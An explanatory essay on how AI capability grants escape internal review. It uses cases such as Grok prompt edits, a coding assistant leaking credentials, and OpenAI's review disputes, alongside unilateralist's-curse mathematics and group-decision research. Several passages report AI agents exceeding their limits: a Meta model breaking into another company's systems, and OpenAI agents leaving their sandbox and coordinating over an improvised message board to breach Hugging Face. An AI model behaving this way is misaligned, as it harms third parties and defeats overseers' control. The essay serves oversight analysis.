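# Unilateral decisions to give AI systems new capabilities, and how developers' internal oversight handles them

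## What it means to give an AI system a capability unilaterally

In February 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line to the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok that made it ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, the employee thought the change would help and did not ask anyone at the company to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

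xAI reversed the edit quickly, and as incidents go it was a minor one. Larger cases have the same shape, though: one person or team changes what an AI system can do, and the colleagues who should have had a say find out afterwards. Four terms help to describe them. A *capability grant* is a decision that lets an AI system do something it could not do before, through a feature, a tool, a credential (a password, key or token that opens some other system), network access, a changed instruction or the removal of a safeguard. A *unilateral decision* is one that a person or team takes without the consultation or approval that the organisation's rules, or the stakes, called for. A *decision right* is the recognised authority to approve, refuse or stop something. A *fait accompli* is a decision that others learn of only when reversing it has become costly.

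Most capability grants are not unilateral in this sense. An engineer who lets a coding assistant read one folder of test files doesn't need anyone's permission, and requiring committee approval for such grants would slow work down too much. The phrase "or the stakes" makes the definition harder to apply, because a critic can call a decision unilateral even where the company had no rule against it. The person who made the decision will often reply that the stakes were low. Some of the disagreement in the documented cases is about how high the stakes were.

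### Learned ability and permission

Researchers use the word "capability" in two ways. Often they mean what a model has learned to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses it this way, for the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and distinguishes capabilities from affordances and permissions. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities a system has for acting on the world, such as an internet connection or a machine on which to run code. *Permissions* are its authorisations to use them. A model that has learned to write a persuasive email can't send it without an email account. A system may be able to open a social media site and read the posts but lack permission to publish, and permission to publish has no effect if the system can't reach the site.

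*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes a framework for governing agents, which are AI systems that use tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse. It uses "capability" to mean the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. The word has the same meaning in "capability grant". People make a grant by changing what a model can reach or what it may do there, which doesn't require retraining the model.

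*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do. In simplified notation, K is the set of actions the agent can technically produce, given its model, tools, credentials and surroundings. A is the ceiling of authority declared by the agent's principal, the person or organisation with authority over it. The agent's effective authority at any moment lies within A, and neither a larger K nor a grander role for the agent raises that ceiling. The worrying actions are those in K but outside A, which the agent can take but nobody has authorised. For example, an engineer who leaves a production password where the agent will read it enlarges K without changing A.

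Ability and permission interact. Browser access that is harmless when a model can barely fill in a form may not be harmless after someone swaps in a stronger model that can find unknown security flaws. Partly for this reason, Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) recommended that proposals to change a system's affordances undergo auditing. Audits would then take place when a system's access changes, as well as when a new model arrives. The obvious objection is that developers change access all the time, so auditing every change would be burdensome. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* responds by proposing more scrutiny for more capable systems and less for the rest.

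### Kinds of grant

Decisions to give an AI system a new capability are most visible when the capability is a product feature, because the company advertises it. For example, someone had to decide to give Grok the "Unhinged Mode" that Nolan describes, which produces answers that xAI says it intends to be objectionable.

Tools and credentials attract less notice and can give a system more access than the person handing them over intends. In one incident described by the security vendor NordLayer, a project's instructions pointed an AI coding assistant to a file containing an access token it needed. The file also held production passwords and a token for an internal human resources system. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that the assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. In another of NordLayer's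 incidents, an employee found that the company's official connection kept an assistant out of some internal documentation, asked whether a new token would get it in, and learned that it would. The employee may only have wanted to save time. NordLayer has an interest in such stories, but the ways these assistants gained access are ordinary.

Network access determines whether a mistake stays inside a test. In August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta's spokesperson said Irregular, an independent testing firm, had accidentally given the model internet access by misconfiguring the test. Calling an accident a "decision" stretches the word, but the case belongs here because someone set up the environment and someone could have checked it before the model ran.

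Developers also switch safeguards off on purpose, because they learn little about a model's most dangerous capabilities if it refuses every task. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of a testing procedure when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that those safeguards would have prevented the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), though this is the company's assessment of its own safeguards.

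An edited system prompt fits the definition least well. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user speaks to it. Editing it changes the model's behaviour more than its ability, because the edit neither trains the model nor connects it to anything new. But the edit reaches a live system in the same way as a new tool or a wider permission. An employee with the right access changes the configuration, and the change reaches users without a training run or product launch. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list prompt edits alongside tool changes, noting that staff may be able to modify system prompts, adjust behavioural guidelines or change a model's links to other tools. A company that fails to notice an unreviewed prompt edit may also miss other unreviewed changes. Deleting a sentence from the prompt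 can also fully count as giving the model a capability, if that sentence was all that kept it from using a tool it already had.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, tends to involve several of these grants at once. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can get access no customer's chatbot would, including the ability to read proprietary code, write experimental code and start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that, without limits set in advance, such systems may have read, write and execute permissions on their own or their successors' weights or oversight mechanisms. This is a possibility the paper raises, not a finding about any particular company.

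### Four failures

When a grant escapes review, it matters how. Four different failures can lead to the same result, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes no rule requires a review, so a person can give an AI system a new capability without asking for approval and without breaking any procedure. This happens most easily when use grows gradually, since a rule that applies "before deployment" has no effect if nobody can say when deployment began.

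In other cases a rule existed and someone bypassed it. When Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI said that whoever had edited its prompt had circumvented the existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The February edit is harder to classify. Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked anyone, which suggests that a rule was missing or ignored, but he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, as eWeek reported. If so, some check existed but failed. He concluded that "the system is working as it should", because the prompts were public and users had caught the problem.

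Someone may also give reviewers or overseers false information. For example, a manager might say that the safety team has approved a launch when it has not, or that a change is too small to need approval. Requiring a second signature offers little protection if the second person relies on the first one's account. These cases are the hardest to settle afterwards, because whether a false statement was a lie, a misunderstanding or an honest mistake about the rules depends on what the speaker knew at the time. The people best placed to say are usually in dispute with one another.

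Finally, a local team may make a decision within its remit that those above it never learn of. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes decisions that may fit this category. In late May 2026, an internal team saw that models under test were reaching the open internet from their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Whether this was this kind of failure depends on who else heard of the warnings and when. Leaving a test running after an alert adds no new access,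 but it lets the agents keep whatever access they have found.

One case can involve more than one of these failures. A new rule helps where there was none, helps less when someone is willing to evade it, and does nothing about a false assurance.

### How a grant becomes a fait accompli

A team might let a coding agent merge its own changes into shared software without a human check. If the agent is useful, colleagues could come to depend on it within a few weeks without deciding to, as they stop reading small changes, take on extra projects and write scripts that assume the agent will work overnight.

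Once an agent has a new capability, the burden of making the case shifts from the person who wanted to grant it to the person who wants to remove it. That person must say which projects will be delayed and face the colleagues running them. The harm they fear may never happen, but switching the agent off would disrupt work immediately.

Formal reviewers start with the system as it already is. Once the agent can merge its own changes, they decide whether to take that power away or allow one small addition to it, rather than whether the agent should have it in the first place. Kwon and Casper give an example in which a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools and workflows through February. By March its abilities may differ substantially from those the company assessed, yet no single change looked large enough to report. Kwon and Casper are concerned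 with disclosure to regulators, but an internal reviewer who looks only at the latest change has the same problem.

Commercial pressure works in the same direction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* predicts that even developers who begin carefully will grant more affordances and permissions over time, because doing so is profitable and rivals will do the same. The same work acknowledges that tight limits make a system less useful, which society may not always want. Dependence on a capability can simply be a sign that granting it was a good idea. A fait accompli is still wrong, even when the outcome is fine, because the people with the decision right never got to make the decision.

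Some unilateral decisions are easy to reverse. xAI could undo the February edit at once because it was a line of text, users could read it, and nobody had built anything on it. Network access is harder to reverse, because a company can close a connection immediately but may be unable to undo what its agents did while it was open. Tom's Guide reports that by late September 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organisations possibly affected by its models.

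### From training to release

Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, first on large amounts of text and other data, then usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Approval could come before a training run starts or before a paused one resumes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted one of those larger runs on August 28, 2026, under new safety and security requirements.

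Testing overlaps with training. Approval for testing should cover the test environment, its tools and connections, and any safeguard the testers want to switch off.

The next stage is use by the company's own staff. OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Staff cannot start using the model until it passes this check on whether it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let Claude Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* identifies this review as an overlooked detail.

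A developer can release a model in steps, with an approval before each. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and decided not to make it generally available. OpenAI offered Astra to selected organisations first and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

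In principle, this gives a developer at least four chances to refuse, but in practice the stages overlap. Kwon and Casper observe that a model inside a company may go from an experiment to something staff rely on without any moment that clearly counts as deployment, in which case a check tied to deployment never happens. Changes also continue after release. The employee who edited Grok's prompt did so when the chatbot was already public, after the stage for any approval that xAI required before launch.

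## Why one person's judgement is risky, and when a group does no better

By Babuschkin's account, the xAI employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025 thought the change would help. If several colleagues with the same access had considered the same edit and decided against it, their restraint would have made no difference, because the change needed only one person in favour. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Each of them estimates the action's value with some error, and the person who overestimates it most is the most likely to act.

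This can happen even when nobody is selfish or reckless. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the "winner's curse". If bidders' estimates of an item's value are right on average, the highest estimate is probably too high, and the bidder who made it wins and overpays. The likely overpayment grows with the number of bidders. The winner loses their own money, though, whereas a mistaken unilateral decision harms everybody.

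### A worked example

In the model, N people each consider an act whose true value, V, none of them knows. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and the errors are independent. A person acts if their estimate is above zero. If each person has a chance p of estimating a harmful act to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of the N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would take this harmful act whenever their error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time (probability 0.1587).

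Each person holds back with a probability of 0.8413. In a group of five, all five hold back with a probability of 0.8413^5, or 0.422, so the act goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten people, that probability falls to 0.8413^10, or 0.178, and the act goes ahead 82% of the time, even though each person is as careful as before. The highest of five errors averages about 1.16, so the most enthusiastic of the five will typically value this harmful act at around +0.16 and think it slightly worth doing.

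The same five people do much better if they vote. A majority gets it wrong only if at least three of them overestimate the act's value by more than 1. The probability is 10 × 0.1587^3 × 0.8413^2 = 0.0283 for exactly three, 5 × 0.1587^4 × 0.8413 = 0.0027 for exactly four, and 0.1587^5 = 0.0001 for all five, which adds up to 3.1%. If the five average their estimates instead, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1/√5, or 0.447. An error of 1 is then 2.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the average exceeds it 1.3% of the time. Averaging does better than voting because a vote leaves out how good or bad each person thinks the act is.

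A company can reduce the chance of this mistake by limiting how many people can act alone. If it withdraws the credentials of five out of ten people, the chance falls from 82% to 58%. If it gives the decision right to one person, the chance falls to 16%, even if that person's judgement is no better than anyone else's. But these figures hold only if everyone who can act has considered acting. Hundreds of engineers may be able to change a system prompt while only a handful ever think of a particular edit, and the company won't usually know how many did.

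### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position follow a *principle of conformity*, which means becoming less likely to act alone or block something alone, by enough to cancel out the group's bias. The paper describes three ways to do this.

The most obvious way to reduce this risk is for people to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, which may resolve some of the disagreement. But this takes time, and the people involved may not know who else is considering the same act. Sometimes describing the idea is itself dangerous, as with a method of making a virus more transmissible. People can also know all the same facts and still disagree.

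Another option is for each person to discount their own estimate, just as an experienced bidder bids less than they think an item is worth. Someone about to act alone considers the possibility that nobody else is willing to do it. In that case, the others have probably looked at the same act and thought it a bad idea, which is evidence against it. The paper calculates how cautious to be when the true values of possible acts and people's errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate exceeds 0.54. If four can, the threshold rises to 1.

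In the worked example, four people who act on any estimate above zero take the harmful act 49.9% of the time, and raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to 8.8%. But with the higher threshold, all four would pass up an act worth +1 about 6% of the time, which they would almost never have done before. Few people could do this calculation at work, and according to the paper, the approach may often be infeasible.

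The last option is to keep one's own opinion but let a rule decide what happens, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that everyone follows will remove the bias, even one that lets the tallest person decide. More sensible rules are to defer to existing laws and institutions or to hold a majority vote. Someone who can't organise a vote can ask how it would probably go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines.

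It is less clear who should get a vote. Polling only those able to act might skew the result, since some people never developed the means to act because they thought the project was a bad idea. Something similar could happen at an AI company, where the engineers who hold the credentials for a new agent tool are likely to be the ones who wanted it, so a vote among them would lean towards using it.

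Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that society often already limits the problem. He gives the example of a researcher whose computer screening finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of drug development check for such dangers. Likewise, he argues that it is good for entrepreneurs to try their ideas, even though most are probably wrong about them.

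His argument works where later checks exist. An engineer who proposes a risky new tool to a review board is in the same position as the researcher with the molecule. But when an engineer edits the prompt of a live chatbot, the change reaches users without anyone else checking it. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and in 2016 he placed future AI, though not the AI of that time, in all three. He also singles out large technology companies, because they can release a product to many people at once, and a popular product is hard to regulate away even if it does harm.

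### When anyone can say no

If a company lets anyone block a capability grant, one person's error is enough to stop a good one. Suppose an act is worth +1 and any of five people can veto it. Each of them vetoes it if their error is below −1, which again has a probability of 0.1587, so at least one of them blocks this good act 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard such "spoiling" as the same curse in reverse, and cite the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution alone.

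The table applies the model to six rules that a group of five might adopt.

| Rule | Harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Good act (+1) does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any two people must favour it | 18% | 0.3% |
| One designated person decides | 16% | 16% |
| A majority must favour it | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| The average estimate decides | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All five must favour it | 0.01% | 58% |

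The second row is a loose version of *two-person approval*, a rule that a change takes effect only after a second authorised person accepts it. It cuts the chance of the harmful act from 58% to 18% and almost never blocks a good one. It is loose because the person proposing the change can ask each colleague in turn until one agrees. If one designated person must give the second approval, and the other four can only propose, the harmful act goes ahead about 8% of the time, but the designated person also blocks the good act 16% of the time.

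The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The table counts both kinds equally, but one is often worse than the other. Wrongly giving an agent network access can do lasting harm, while wrongly refusing it may delay the project by a week. For a decision like that, a rule that blocks some good changes can be worth having.

### The lone objector

Sometimes the person who disagrees with everyone else is right. The unilateralist's curse has different implications for such people depending on whether they want to stop something, warn others about it or make it public.

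Someone who alone halts a training run or a launch is spoiling in the paper's sense, and should ask why none of their colleagues has done the same. But many stops are temporary. If an engineer pauses a test on Friday and the people responsible can restart it on Monday, the engineer has decided very little and has given the others time to deliberate. The curse applies fully only when a stop is hard to reverse, for example when it ruins an experiment that nobody can repeat.

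The principle of conformity is no reason for an employee to withhold a warning, because a warning leaves the decision with the people who have the right to make it and gives them more information, as the deliberation route requires. Information that is dangerous in itself is an exception, but even then the employee can usually tell one or two people with the authority to act.

Whistleblowing is a harder case, because publication can't be undone and any one insider can do it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the American war in Vietnam. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept silent, which many would now consider a bad outcome. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may be more likely to remember unilateral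 acts that went well than those that went badly. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported the leak.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, goes further and argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. The essay points out that loyalty to friends, lost promotions and lawsuits already discourage people from breaking with their group, and that a general principle of conformity would discourage them further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle would make things worse if other pressures already hold people back too much.

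Inside an AI company, those pressures probably weigh more on someone who objects to a new permission for an agent than on someone who grants it. Granting a useful permission helps a product ship, and colleagues may be grateful, whereas objecting holds up their work. If so, the case for conformity is stronger for capability grants than for objections to them.

A commenter on the essay points out that the model assumes everyone involved is trying to serve the common good. In Ellsberg's case, many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was weak evidence that leaking was wrong. The silence of employees who built a system, or who own shares in the company that sells it, could be weak evidence for the same reason. An employee in doubt can still look for a second opinion outside that circle by going to a board member or a regulator before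 going to the press. The law may or may not protect an employee who does this, but a regulator can at least check the claim before anything irreversible happens.

### When the reviewers make the same mistake

A majority of five makes the mistake only 3.1% of the time because the five errors are independent. Suppose instead all five have read the same flawed test report and know nothing else about the system. They will all reach the same judgement, so the vote will be unanimous whether it is right or wrong, and the group will approve the harmful act 16% of the time, as often as one person would.

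Partly shared errors also make a group much less reliable. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the error in the average of five estimates has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.775. The group then approves the harmful act 9.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the errors are independent. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because the shared half of the variance remains however many there are, which keeps the approval rate from falling below 7.9%.

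Shared optimism has a similar effect. If everyone's estimate is half a point too high because the whole company wants the product to succeed, a majority vote of five people will be wrong 17% of the time.

Armstrong describes such a case in biology. When critics challenged experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviews by scientists with similar priorities. These reviews had developed to handle ordinary research problems, and he saw no reason to think they suited a small chance of a very large disaster.

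People can also hold different information and still make the same mistake. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each sees two facts against one, so all three vote "guilty". But together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones, so they would acquit if they shared everything they knew. Psychologists have been testing whether groups do this for forty years.

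### Experiments on what groups leave unsaid

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 American university students to read descriptions of three fictional candidates for student body president and then meet in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had the best full profile, with eight positive items, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative.

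In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In others, the experimenters split up the information so that A looked worse than he was. Each member saw all four of A's negative items but only two of the eight positive ones, and each saw a different two. In one version of the split, members also saw all of B's positive items but only one of B's negative ones. Each group still had the complete profiles between its members, and the experimenters told everyone that other members might know things they didn't. Researchers now call this kind of problem a *hidden profile*, because people can see the best choice only once they combine what they know.

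Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. Discussion tended to strengthen the initial error. In the version that favoured B, 61% of the students preferred B before they talked and 75% did afterwards.

Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and someone is more likely to mention a fact when more people know it. If each of four members has, say, a 30% chance of raising any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. The unilateralist's curse follows the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N. Tests of what the students remembered fit this account. After discussion, members of the groups with split information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had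 all read beforehand, but no more of the bad points that others could have told them.

Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, so in another version of the split they gave half of each group a reason to prefer B and the other half a reason to prefer C, but these groups did no better. The seven groups with split information that chose A had all started with at least two members who favoured him.

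Later experiments mostly support this. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis combined 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, which summarises their results, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split than when everyone had all of it. The same summary reports that larger groups typically talk for longer and spend more of that time on what everybody already knows. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which most groups still chose the worse option, even though members were given the same goals and paid for good choices.

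The experimenters designed these tasks to mislead, and a real review may involve no hidden profile at all. But one could arise at an AI company. Everyone in the meeting might know the launch date, the demonstration that went well and what competitors are doing. Only one tester might know that the model got around a restriction, and only someone in security might know that no other restriction protects a certain database. Each fact might seem minor to a person who doesn't know the other.

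Giving the review to several AI systems may not avoid the failings of human groups. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the hidden-profile experiment to AI agents. Each agent receives the shared information and one private clue, and the agents then discuss the problem. The resulting test, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks that a single agent can usually solve with all the information but rarely with only its own part. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way to manage communication between such agents, cites HiddenBench as evidence that groups of language models reproduce many of the failures seen in human groups. It also warns that discussion between models can amplify shared errors, which is a particular concern if the reviewers are copies of one model.

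### What this means for a review meeting

The most direct lesson is to circulate the evidence in writing before the meeting. That moves a group from the condition in which 18% chose the best candidate towards the one in which 83% did. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) supports this. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed, not on how much they discussed the facts they all had.

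Giving everyone all the information may lead them to neglect the unfavourable parts. In Stasser and Titus's fully informed groups, members remembered fewer of the winning candidate's bad points after the discussion than before it. Stasser and Titus suggest that these members were overloaded and coped by concentrating on information that supported the favourite. The candidate profiles contained only 48 short items in total, while test results for a frontier model can run to hundreds of pages. A short document that puts the unfavourable findings first would probably help more than a complete one.

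Reviewers should also form a view before they hear anyone else's. Once the head of a product team says that a launch looks fine, later estimates are not independent, so the 3.1% figure for a majority vote no longer applies. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a blog post summarising a 2004 review of the research, reports that people who try to recall the relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention what only they know.

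But this can't be enough by itself. Before their discussion, Stasser and Titus's students privately recorded their preferences and wrote down everything they could remember about each candidate, and most of the groups with split information still chose the wrong candidate. The experimenters kept those notes, however, so no student read what the others had written. A company could instead ask each reviewer for a verdict and the facts behind it, especially any that others may not have heard, and circulate the answers before anyone speaks.

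Many organisations also appoint someone to argue against the proposal. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the crucial facts are more deeply hidden, and Stasser and Titus's results suggest why. Their groups gained nothing from an argument between supporters of B and C, because neither side argued for A. A dissenter who knows only what everyone else knows can do little more than weigh the same facts differently. The role would suit someone who has worked with the system and seen it fail, or who at least has the time and access to find people who have.

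## 2022–2023: GPT-4 features and tests that had not passed OpenAI's safety board

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review powerful new AI models before either company released them. According to former directors, executives and staff of OpenAI, people got around that review, or wrongly said that it had happened or wasn't needed, at least three times in 2022 and 2023. A fourth dispute, about the launch of ChatGPT, concerns OpenAI's board of directors, not the DSB.

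Much of the evidence comes from people who fell out with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Some of it emerged only because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company. Altman and OpenAI dispute parts of the evidence, and no court has decided who is right.

### What the Deployment Safety Board did

OpenAI had worked with Microsoft since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft built those models into products such as its search engine, Bing. Either company could therefore make the same model available to the public.

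Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a document for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a product built on it. Teams from both companies wrote up how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. This could include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then did its own second review of the finished product, where filters and other limits can change what users see.

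Microsoft's description of the DSB doesn't name any members or explain how they reached decisions. It is therefore unclear whether either company could block a release alone, or what was supposed to happen if the two companies disagreed.

The document, dated October 26, 2023, is also Microsoft's account of its own conduct, and most of the events below had already happened by then. Microsoft said that the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. That could still be true if the DSB reviewed GPT-4 only after someone had tested it on users.

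Unlike the DSB, the board of directors ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and it could dismiss the chief executive. Several directors did not work at the company, so they depended on Altman and his staff to tell them what the DSB had approved. OpenAI has since given much of this oversight to other bodies, including its internal Safety Advisory Group and a board-level Safety and Security Committee.

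### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had been a director since 2021, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board beforehand. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Six months before the podcast, she had helped to dismiss Altman and then lost her own seat.

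Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified similarly in court in 2026. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony calls for caution because she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, although Toner had made the same complaint two years earlier.

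At a United Nations conference that week, Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. He said OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and had talked to the board about its plans for releasing models. Bret Taylor, who became board chair after Altman's dismissal, replied for OpenAI. He cited an outside review of the dismissal and said that "over 95% of employees" had asked for Altman's return, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Neither the review nor the employees' support shows whether the directors knew about ChatGPT in advance.

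Toner and Altman may both be right, since the board could have discussed a general plan for releasing models in the autumn and still been surprised by a particular product in November. ChatGPT ran on a version of a model that outside developers could already pay to use, so the people building it may have seen a free chat page as a small addition. Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular.

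Whether the launch was a unilateral decision depends on what the directors were entitled to know. If no rule required Altman to tell them about new products, the complaint can only be that he should have told them because the stakes were high. Those stakes were much easier to see a week later, when more than a million people had signed up. By then, the launch was hard to reverse, because taking ChatGPT down would have disappointed those users and given competitors an opening.

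Of the four failures described earlier, the ChatGPT launch is closest to the one in which managers make a decision within their remit and the people above them never hear about it. Toner and Zilis did not say in these accounts that ChatGPT had skipped the DSB. A rule requiring the chief executive to notify the directors before any public launch would have dealt with their complaint and taken OpenAI very little effort.

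### The features that Altman said were approved

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker*. It drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Tom’s Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*. They reported that at a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel, the DSB, had approved several features of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

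The *New Yorker* named two of these features. One would let customers fine-tune GPT-4, which means training it further on their own examples so that it does a particular task better. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals if a customer trains it on answers it would normally decline to give. The other feature would make GPT-4 available as a personal assistant. Letting an assistant see someone's messages or act for them makes it more useful, but its mistakes can then do more damage.

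The journalist Keach Hagey gave a slightly different account in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. She wrote that Altman said the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. The two accounts are consistent if fine-tuning and the personal assistant were the two unapproved enhancements, but Hagey's count and the *New Yorker*'s names come from separate reports, and nobody has published the approval records.

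Both versions are press reporting about a private meeting, but Toner has made the general accusation in her own name. According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said that "on multiple occasions" Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors could therefore hardly know how well those processes were working. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* adds that, in her view, they also couldn't know what might need to change. When Engadget asked for comment, OpenAI pointed to Taylor's statement to the podcast, which said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues.

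If the reports are accurate, Altman gave the directors false information, but this doesn't establish that he lied. He might have confused approval of GPT-4 with approval of each feature, or repeated what an employee had told him. Toner thinks there were too many such errors to excuse. Hetzner quotes her as saying that Altman could always come up with an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when the board raised a concern.

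It is also unclear how much harm the false assurance could have done. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without fine-tuning and did not offer fine-tuning until November, when it opened it to a limited group of developers, so there was time for a review. But if nobody had asked for the papers, the directors would have believed during those months that the review was over and had no reason to ask about it again.

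Any director could have made Toner's request. It worked because the DSB's approvals left a written record that someone other than Altman could check. A company could make such checks routine by having the reviewers send each decision directly to the directors, so that the manager who wants the launch doesn't have to report on its safety review.

### Microsoft's test in India

The new, AI-powered Bing alarmed people in the United States. Its chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, held a disturbing conversation with a *New York Times* columnist. Microsoft said afterwards, in February 2023, that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", according to Semafor. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that Sydney had already rattled users months before the new Bing launched.

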